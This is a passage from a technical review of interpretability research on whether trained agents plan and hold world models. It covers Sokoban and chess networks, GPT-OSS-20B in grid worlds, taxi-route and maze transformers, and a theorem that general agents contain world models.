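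The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the shape of the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and carries them from one step to the next. The layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every square and read mainly from that square and its eight neighbours. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

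The usual definition of planning in reinforcement learning assumes an explicit model of the world, so Bush and colleagues needed another. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

They tested the first condition with probes, the second by watching how the decoded plans changed from tick to tick, and the third with interventions.

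### Two arrows for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended.

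The values define two directed graphs with the squares as nodes. In the box graph, an edge runs from a square to its right-hand neighbour if the agent will push a box off that square to the right. A path of these edges from a box to a target is a plan for that box. In the walking graph, an edge runs into a square from its left-hand neighbour if the agent will step onto that square from the left, and a path of these edges is a walking route. Each square can have only one outgoing edge in the box graph, so if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the graph shows only the earlier crossing.

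To decode the value at square $(x, y)$, a linear probe multiplies the 32 activations $g_{x,y}$ stored there by a learned vector $w_k$ for each value $k$:

$$l_k = w_k^{T} g_{x,y}$$

The probe then picks the value with the highest $l_k$. It has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a route by itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, tested them on 1,000 others, and compared them with baseline probes that took the board as input instead of the activations. They also trained larger probes that read a 3 × 3 block of squares.

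Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five values. The F1 score for a value is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with that value and is usually right when it predicts that value. The figures below are averages of their published scores for the second layer.

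| Fact about the square | Probe reads | From activations | From the board alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent steps on from | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Where the agent steps on from | 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Which way a box leaves | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Which way a box leaves | 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is weak because its input doesn't show whether there is a wall on a neighbouring square. The 3 × 3 baseline is fairer, and it still falls far short. But both are linear probes, and a proper route-finding program could get good arrows from the same board. The comparison therefore shows that the network has already computed the routes, but not how. Enlarging the probes on the activations to as much as 7 × 7 squares improved them little, which suggests that the network stores the information about a square at that square.

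The agent apparently organises its plan by place rather than as a sequence of moves over time, such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues tested for such a sequence by training probes on the activations of a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but did only slightly better than their baseline.

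### A blocked route, worked by hand

This invented board copies a type of level in which Bush and colleagues added a wall after the agent's first step. The agent (@) stands on C1, the only box is on C2, and the target (T) is C4. Arrows show which way a box will leave each square, and a dot means that no box will ever leave that square. The wall (#) appears on C3 before the agent has moved the box.

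```
    First plan            Revised plan

    A  B  C  D            A  B  C  D
 1  .  .  @  .         1  .  .  @  .
 2  .  .  ↓  .         2  .  ↓  ←  .
 3  .  .  ↓  .         3  .  ↓  #  .
 4  .  .  T  .         4  .  →  T  .
```

The first plan is the path C2 → C3 → C4. The agent only has to walk down twice. A wall on C3 blocks this path, and the shortest remaining route for the box is C2 → B2 → B3 → B4 → C4.

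To push the box, the agent has to stand on the side opposite the direction of the push. It must be on D2 to push left, B1 to push down and A4 to push right. Starting from C1, it walks to D1, D2, C2, C1, B1, B2, B3, A3, A4 and B4, and four of these ten moves are pushes. If A4 were also a wall, the arrows for the box would still look like a valid plan, but the agent could never get behind the box for the last push. An agent that evaluates its plans has to notice this kind of problem.

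The agent's own arrows are harder to read. In the walking graph, edges lead from C1 to both D1 and B1 because the agent leaves C1 twice, but the graph doesn't show which edge comes first. Bush and colleagues similarly explain that their probes for future actions performed poorly because the arrows usually don't show which of several planned paths the agent will take next.

In one level that the researchers designed, the decoded plan at first took a box straight down to a target. After they blocked that route, the plan changed within a few steps to take the box left, down and right.

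### Forward from the boxes, backward from the targets

In the first few ticks, short chains of arrows grow forward from the boxes while others grow backward from the targets, until the two sets meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. It can save a lot of computation because two short searches usually cover fewer possibilities than one long search. Several chains often grow during the same tick, as one would expect from a network that updates all squares together, whereas standard search programs extend one position at a time.

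Some early routes later disappear. In one level, the first decoded route ran down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing a box along it would have shut the agent out of part of the board. Over the next ticks, a longer route that left the corridor free replaced it. In other levels, the routes for two boxes led to the same target until one route changed to another target. Bush and colleagues take such revisions as evidence for their second condition. The evidence is qualitative, with five hand-made levels for each pattern, so we can't tell from it how often the agent corrects a bad plan. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

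The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The decoded plans predicted its later behaviour better as it computed for longer. Another test measured how far the search reaches, using levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target earns an immediate point but blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra steps when the corridor had length 2, but it needed two extra steps to do so at length 10 and three at length 14. This fits a search that moves backward from the far end by a few squares per tick and must reach the entrance before the agent's first push.

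Bush and colleagues also tested the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. It began to solve more levels when given extra time in the same period that the probes' scores rose. This is only a correlation, and many of an agent's abilities improve early in training.

The DRC agent's network has a structure that suits a game played on a grid, which raises the question of whether a different network would also plan. Bush and colleagues trained an ordinary image-style network of 24 blocks, with no memory and no repeated ticks. The arrows decoded from it became more accurate with each layer, up to about layer 10 for the boxes and layer 16 for the agent. This network seems to refine its plan from layer to layer, much as the DRC agent does over time. Bush and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

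### Steering the agent onto the longer route

To test whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into its activations. The vector $w_k$ that a probe uses to recognise a value can also serve to insert that value:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers made 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to all squares of the short route. They also added the vector for a direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had gone that way. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar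 length.

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their results varied widely between sets. Any strong disturbance along the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. The trained vectors did far better, so their directions matter. When the researchers left out the "never" marks and only pointed the agent towards the long route, the success rate fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's. A good part of the effect on the agent's path therefore comes from the "never" marks on the short route.

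A more telling test used 200 further levels with a corridor whose entrance the agent can block. The agent solves none of them without extra time. In one version, the researchers only added an arrow at the entrance, representing the agent stepping into the corridor, and changed nothing about the nearby box. In the second layer, this was highly successful at making the agent push the box out of the way instead of onto the target. Adding the representation of a later move thus changed an earlier move. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looked for this effect in couplets and mostly failed to find it.

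### How the weights extend a path and choose between paths

These experiments show that the agent uses its arrows, but not how it produces them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of that question by studying the weights of a similar network, also with three layers and three ticks, that had trained for two billion steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes were unnecessary. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of these numbers taken over all squares, so it forms a small picture of the board. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand and identified 59 as path channels, which represent future movements of the boxes or the agent. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps,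 and others, the long-term channels, cover steps ten to fifty. If two boxes will cross a square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the later crossing until the earlier one is over.

Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

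Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. To test this, they tried to change the agent's next action. Editing the channels for the agent's movements worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using probes. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, each with a margin of error of more than two points. These results support the criticism well for the agent's path but much less for the boxes.

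The path channels also made the weights readable. The network starts a plan by activating squares next to the boxes and targets. It then lengthens the plan with what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. A kernel is the small block of weights that a convolution applies at every square. Without the gates that regulate the network's memory, the forward kernels for a push to the right do roughly this:

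$$\mathrm{right}(x+1, y) \leftarrow \mathrm{right}(x+1, y) + w \cdot \mathrm{right}(x, y)$$

$$\mathrm{down}(x+1, y) \leftarrow \mathrm{down}(x+1, y) + u \cdot \mathrm{right}(x, y)$$

The first line continues the route in a straight line, and the second turns it downward. Because $w$ is larger than $u$, the network extends routes straight by default and turns them mainly when something is in the way. Other kernels extend routes backward from the targets in the same way. Together, these weights encode where a box ends up after each push, so the network has learned part of a world model that nobody built into it.

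Two further mechanisms remove bad routes. Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the same kernels carry these values back along the route, weakening it. The short-term channels for different directions also suppress one another at each square, so only the strongest direction remains active. On the board above, suppose "down" has a strength of 1 on C2 and "left" has 0.6 (invented numbers). The new wall puts −1 into the "down" channel at C3. If the kernel passes half of that back to C2, "down" drops to 0.5, so "left" is now stronger and suppresses it.

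Taufeeque and colleagues tested both mechanisms by disabling them. In one large level, they made the negative values near a wall positive, and the network connected its route through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when a nearby negative value seemed to be weakening a route. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions. When they cut the connections through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active.

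Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers fix a failure. The network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15, because the signal fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 raised this limit to 25 × 25. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had the same kinds of channels and kernels, although all five had the same architecture and were trained on the same game.

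The network usually finds the shortest route because a shorter chain connects first, not because it measures length. To test the two explanations separately, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares to go. The network chose the longer one. Training penalises every step, so they see this as a small gap between the goal that training rewarded and the one the network pursues, though they consider this particular gap harmless. They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that pursues goals by its own internal reasoning.

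### Could rules of thumb produce the same arrows?

A rule of thumb picks a move from the current board without working out what will follow. A rule such as "if nothing stands between a box and a target in the same row, push along the row" would put correct arrows on many squares, and a probe would find them. High probe scores could therefore come from either planning or a large collection of such rules. Networks do sometimes work by combining rules of thumb. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) cites a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that networks can do arithmetic this way.

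The interventions show that the arrows affect the agent's behaviour. The experiments with long and short routes don't show much more than that, because the researchers kept the short route closed throughout and pointed the agent towards the long one. The agent might have completed the long route by following a simple rule, such as "avoid squares marked 'never' and keep heading for the boxes".

The corridor experiment is harder to explain with rules of this kind, because an arrow for a later step changed what the agent did with a box beforehand. The agent also needed more time in longer corridors, which counts against a rule that detects a blocked corridor immediately. The network could have many rules that it applies repeatedly, which is close to what Taufeeque and colleagues found. Repeating simple local rules like "go straight", "turn if blocked" and "keep the strongest" across the board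 produces a search. The arrows come from rules of thumb in this sense, but the rules operate on imagined pushes as well as the current board.

Some of the agent's behaviour looks like habit. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can alter the chosen plan for no good reason. They also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. So the decoded routes account well for where each box goes, but less well for the order in which the agent moves them.

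### Look-ahead in chess

Chess is a harder case because the pieces move in many ways and an opponent replies. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, examines Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. The researchers studied only the policy network, which proposes moves. The network handles each square much as a language model handles a token, so they could apply the usual interpretability tools.

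Jenner and colleagues asked whether a chess network considers its future moves or only recognises promising patterns. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, is often a good move, and a network could learn to play it just by recognising the arrangement of pieces. They concluded that the network does look ahead in certain positions. Bush and colleagues point out that this is a narrower claim than planning as they define it.

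A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), reports that the look-ahead in Leela's network reaches further than previously found, but depends heavily on the position. The network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead. It also seems to consider several possible sequences of moves, like the Sokoban network, which represents competing routes at the same time for a few ticks. No one has yet described the chess network's weights in as much detail as the Sokoban network's.

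*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that Leela's priors, the expectations it learned in training, can override its learned look-ahead. If so, a researcher could correctly decode a good line of play from the network and still fail to predict its move.

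## Do agents hold a map of their environment, and do they act on it?

The Sokoban agent's network has a block of memory for every square of the board, which makes its routes fairly easy to find. A language model acting as an agent has no such layout and reads its surroundings as text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded maps from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through small grid worlds. They then checked whether its moves made sense given those maps. Some researchers measure intentions from behaviour alone, which may not show whether an agent that takes a wrong turn has no interest in the goal or is mistaken about where it is.

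### Decoding a map from GPT-OSS-20B

The agent receives the whole grid as text, with one token per cell for a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent itself. It is told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step it writes reasoning and then outputs one move. The grids range from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The agent made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

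The probe uses activations from the last three tokens before the model starts reasoning. These tokens belong to the chat format and contain nothing about the grid, so any information about the grid in their activations must have come from earlier tokens. Given an activation vector $h$ and the coordinates $(x, y)$ of a cell, the probe predicts the cell's type: agent, goal, wall, open, or padding for positions outside a small grid. Running the probe on every pair of coordinates produces a complete map.

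A nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units classified about 70% of cells correctly across the grid sizes, with a peak of 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe managed only 39.1% on grids of that size. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. For each cell type $c$, a linear probe with these inputs computes a score of the form

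$$s_c = w_c^{T} h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c$$

The activations add the same amount, $w_c^{T} h$, to the score of every cell. The probe can therefore raise the score for "goal" in every cell, but it can't pick out cell (3, 4) in one grid and cell (8, 2) in the next. The probe would fail even if the model had a separate direction for the contents of each cell. A separate linear probe for each position would be a fairer test.

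The decoded maps are blurry. The nonlinear probe recognised 83–99% of goal cells and 72–100% of agent cells, depending on grid size, but also gave these labels to neighbouring cells. Its most likely position for the agent or goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on 15 × 15 grids. It recovered walls less well. The probe's accuracy was 75% before the model reasoned and 60% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that by then the activations mainly carry information about the next move.

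Since the full grid is in the prompt at every step, this agent doesn't need to remember a map and can look up cells through attention instead. Hiding part of the grid would test its memory better. When the researchers tried this, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model, also backtracked needlessly. The researchers left this version of the task for future work.

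### Do the agent's moves fit the decoded map?

At each step, Arghal and colleagues took the most likely agent and goal cells from the decoded map and computed which moves would be optimal if the map were correct. They also computed the optimal moves on the true grid. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 86.9% on the true grid.

The researchers also measured how many of the agent's mistakes would have been correct moves on the decoded map. For example, if the goal is directly to the agent's right but the decoded map places it directly above, stepping up is wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map. The share of such mistakes, called the recovery rate, averaged 57.9%, and ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in full mazes. The researchers take this to mean that many failures come from an inaccurate picture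 of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the goal is above and to the right on an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal, so even random moves would often fit a meaningless map. The published rates imply that about 8% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map, while about 13% were optimal only on the true grid. So when a move was optimal on only one of the two, it was more often the true grid, which would be odd if the decoded map were what the agent actually believed. On 15 × 15 grids, the two shares are about equal.

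Arghal and colleagues attribute the poorer fit to choosing a single cell each for the agent and the goal, which hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate cells, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. Part of this gain is automatic, because more candidates make more moves count as optimal. Mistaken beliefs probably explain some of the agent's errors, but 58% is not a reliable estimate of how many. The measure also can't distinguish an agent that has no goal from one that has a correct map and a real goal but plans badly.

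To test whether the agent uses the map, the team patched activations from a run on one 7 × 7 grid into a run on another. The two grids differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and no move was optimal in both. Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the move in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only when the patch was applied to the tokens that describe the grid or to the token just before the answer.

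The researchers conclude that the information is spread over many layers, but the successful patches would have worked almost regardless of how the model represents the grid. Replacing the grid tokens' activations in every layer amounts to giving the model the other grid, and replacing everything at the last token amounts to giving it the other answer. The other patches may have failed because the model could still read the original grid from the tokens and layers they left unchanged. The experiments therefore don't establish whether GPT-OSS-20B uses the map that the probe finds. In Sokoban, by contrast, editing the decoded routes usually changed the agent's path.

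### Decoded moves and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves from the same kind of activations. Their decoder, a small transformer, predicts all ten moves at once. If it predicted one move at a time and used each prediction to make the next, it could produce a plausible route even if the activations didn't encode one.

The best decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. For longer sequences, though, the earlier activations gave better predictions from the fifth move on. Decoding them gave all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

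Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat because a route to a goal contains straight stretches and seldom doubles back. Suppose a decoder could predict only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and each later move had a 50% chance of repeating the one before. Guessing the same move five times would then be right about 2.6% of the time. The measured 7.3% is still higher, so the activations may contain a rough plan, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks next to the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

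The agent's behaviour also gave some information about its goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The team then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

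The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included a long explanation of how keys open doors, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key first. In either case, the key had no use in the task but still influenced an agent that otherwise seemed almost perfectly goal-directed.

### Is the map coherent?

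The question of whether agents hold a map of their environment and act on it grew out of work on Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model was trained only on lists of moves, but Li and colleagues decoded the state of the board from its activations and showed that this representation affected its predictions. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe could also decode the board. However, a probe can be right about each cell or position while the model still treats the world inconsistently.

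Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence using only a model's outputs. They describe the world as a finite-state automaton whose inputs are moves. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of move sequences that are legal from state $q$, and let $L^m(s)$ be the set of sequences that the model could produce after reading the moves $s$. The model has recovered the world if

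$$L^W(q) = L^m(s)$$

for every state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads to it. In practice, the researchers ignore moves to which the model gives a very low probability.

Checking only the next move is not enough. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns that can each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, yet it has no information about the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations in two ways:

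- Compression: if two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two routes end in different states, the model should accept different continuations, and the differences should match the true map.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, represented as a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi trips, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. Nearly 100% of the models' predicted next turns were legal, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The models did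 much worse on a compression test, which checks whether a model allows the same next directions after two different routes to the same intersection when the destination is also the same. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

Vafa and colleagues sampled a model's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections to draw the map those routes imply. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The map from the random-walk model had streets that ran in the wrong direction for their labels and flyovers that crossed other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan, so occasional random errors can't explain the model's map.

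Othello-GPT is another reason to be cautious about probes. Two versions of the model, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games, did well on the usual tests. On the new measures, the synthetic version did well, but the championship version failed to group most pairs of openings that lead to the same position. It also began to fail as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves into the game.

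### The map inside the taxi model

The taxi model's outputs can't show whether its map is inaccurate or it loses track of its position on an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and found that it loses track of its position.

For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over the moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting vector is a feature for that intersection. Using these features, they could tell where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model uses the features, they "teleported" the taxi from an intersection X to another intersection T, both one move from the destination but in different directions:

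$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at layer 11, and $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the two features. In 200 test scenes, the model chose the move that leads from T to the destination 93% of the time after the edit, 8% of the time when the edit used the features of random intersections, and never without the edit.

The model also represents streets. The researchers inserted the feature for an intersection, gave the model a legal move, and checked which intersection feature grew most. That feature matched the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. Another part of the activations encodes the direction to the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

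The mistakes come from superposition. The 4,516 intersection features lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. The signal for the taxi's true position weakens when the taxi has already driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data. The feature for another intersection can then become stronger and promote a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Many of these mix-ups don't lead to an illegal move, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features.

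Beckmann and colleagues also explain the poor compression score. They examined 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. The activations represented the taxi's position correctly after both routes in every pair, but 94 pairs still failed the compression test. The failures arose later, when the continuations took the taxi into the unfamiliar situations described above. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the score dropped from 0.983 to 0.167.

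Strengthening the feature for the taxi's true position after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. It also raised success on rides with forced detours from 63.1% to 71.9% and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. This repair did not eliminate all failures, and it requires someone to supply the taxi's true position.

The new results rescue only the random-walk model. The table combines the scores from the two papers:

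| Training routes | Compression (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid rides with frequent adverse detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths with altered distances | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 51% | 99.6% |

The models that are best at finding short routes have poor maps, and they fail completely when something pushes them off course. The disagreement about the random-walk model is partly over definitions. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a model has recovered the map by its outputs, and the random-walk model still falls short by that standard, even though it contains a good map. That internal map might not matter to a passenger who wants reliable directions.

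The training method also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers that also learn to predict their own next internal state. The paper reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers and almost none from widening them. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two models of the same size, a linear probe recovered 94.8% of street connections from the one trained to predict its next state and 81.9% from the one that wasn't.

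### Maps in maze-solving transformers

Transformers that learn to solve mazes form representations that look more like ordinary graphs. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) describes a separate linear probe for each position and direction, the kind of test the grid-world study lacked. The probes read the maze's walls from a single vector, taken at the token that marks the start of the path. In the best model, they could do this by the second layer. The model therefore gathers the layout at one token before it outputs any of the route.

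*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) breaks this layout down into sparse-autoencoder features. Some features represent a single edge in the map, such as the connection between cells (4,4) and (4,5). In one model, two features together represent a connection. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the same work showed that the models use these representations causally and can handle more active features than they encountered in training.

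### Forcing a transformer to build a map

Researchers can also build the network so that its map is easy to extract. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues did this in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) for an agent that walks around a room of 15 × 20 cells. Each cell has one of four colours, and the agent sees only the colour of its current cell. Many cells look identical, so the agent has to work out its position from its past moves and observations.

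A transformer learns to predict the next colours. Before it can do so, it has to replace its activation vector $y$ with the nearest of $K = 1{,}000$ stored vectors $d_k$:

$$\phi(y) = \arg\min_{k} \lVert y - d_k \rVert^2$$

Each number $\phi(y)$ becomes a node in a graph. The researchers count how often each action leads from one number to another and draw an edge for every transition that is common enough. An ordinary shortest-path program can then plan on the graph.

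Each method was tested on 200 problems in which the agent had already walked from one cell to another and had to find a shorter route between them.

| Network | Next colour predicted correctly | Found a shorter way | Average length of those paths (optimal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 |
| With stored vectors, trained to predict 1 step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 |
| With stored vectors, trained to predict 3 steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 |

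The second row shows how a network can predict well and still have an inaccurate map. If two distant cells have identical neighbours, the correct prediction for the next step is the same for both, so the network gives them the same node. The graph then contains shortcuts that don't exist in the room. Training the network to predict three steps ahead separates most of these cells, because their wider surroundings differ.

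The plain transformer may still have a map despite its poor result. It had to look for a route by sampling 100 random walks, and even a network with a perfect map would do badly that way. The third network succeeded partly because the external program did all the planning. The agent itself never learned to use the graph. Dedieu and colleagues also note that their method accepts only a fixed set of observation types. For rooms in a 3D simulator, they first had to sort the camera images into 128 groups.

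### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

All these experiments concern particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a general result: if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query its behaviour can work out how its environment responds to actions. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probabilities

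$$P_{ss'}(a) = P(S_{t+1} = s' \mid A_t = a,\, S_t = s)$$

that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The proof assumes that

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other;
- the agent sees the full state, and its choice of action is fully determined by the history and the goal it receives;
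- its goals can be sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences;
- for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

The proof needs the last condition only for a small set of goals, which work like bets. Suppose a robot's key opens a stiff lock with probability 0.7 on each attempt. We ask the robot to make ten attempts and achieve one of two results, either at most $r$ openings or more than $r$. With $r = 6$, "more than 6" is the better option, with a 65% chance. With $r = 7$, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. As we raise $r$ from 0, we therefore see a perfect agent switch from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" at $r = 7$. This is the median number of openings, which Richens and colleagues give as $\lfloor P(n+1) \rfloor$ for $n$ attempts. The probability must therefore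 lie between 7/11 and 8/11, or about 0.64 and 0.73.

More attempts narrow this range, and an imperfect agent widens it. The theorem's general bound on the error of the estimate $\hat{P}$ is

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.7 and goals with 101 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for an agent with a failure rate of 50%. An agent that is reasonably good at long sequences of subgoals must therefore carry accurate information about its world, except for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.014, which is larger than the probability, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

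The theorem doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their procedure also worked for agents that failed completely on some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

This result doesn't establish what form the model takes inside the agent. A table that lists the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the assumptions, and the procedure would recover the probabilities from it, even though the table contains no map and does no planning. The theorem implies that the information is somewhere in a capable agent's activations, because they determine its actions, but a simple probe might not find it. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy,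 not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude many of the agents described above. The taxi models trained on shortest paths fail as soon as someone forces them off course, so they lack the general competence the theorem requires. GPT-OSS-20B received goals with at most three stages (fetch the key, open the door, reach the goal) and did badly when it couldn't see the whole grid. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act randomly, and to agents with a narrower range of abilities.

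## Can an agent be summarised as a graph of states, and can its goals be read from it?

Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers how an agent's world responds to actions. A state-transition graph also records which actions the agent takes in each state, so it describes both the agent and its world. Researchers build these graphs from the hidden states of a recurrent network or from records of behaviour, and either method can produce a graph small enough to read. Inferring a goal from such a graph is harder, because someone has to propose the goal first, and several goals may fit the same graph.

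### Finite-state machines from a recurrent network

A recurrent network's hidden state is a vector of real numbers with far too many possible values to list. To turn the network into a finite-state machine, or automaton, which has a short list of states, researchers have to decide which vectors count as the same state.

Early methods made this decision in advance, by dividing each number's range into equal intervals or by clustering the vectors. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, refine the division as they go. Their networks read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. They use L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which constructs a machine from the answers to two kinds of query:

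- A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string. Running the network gives the answer.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine agrees with the network on every string. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

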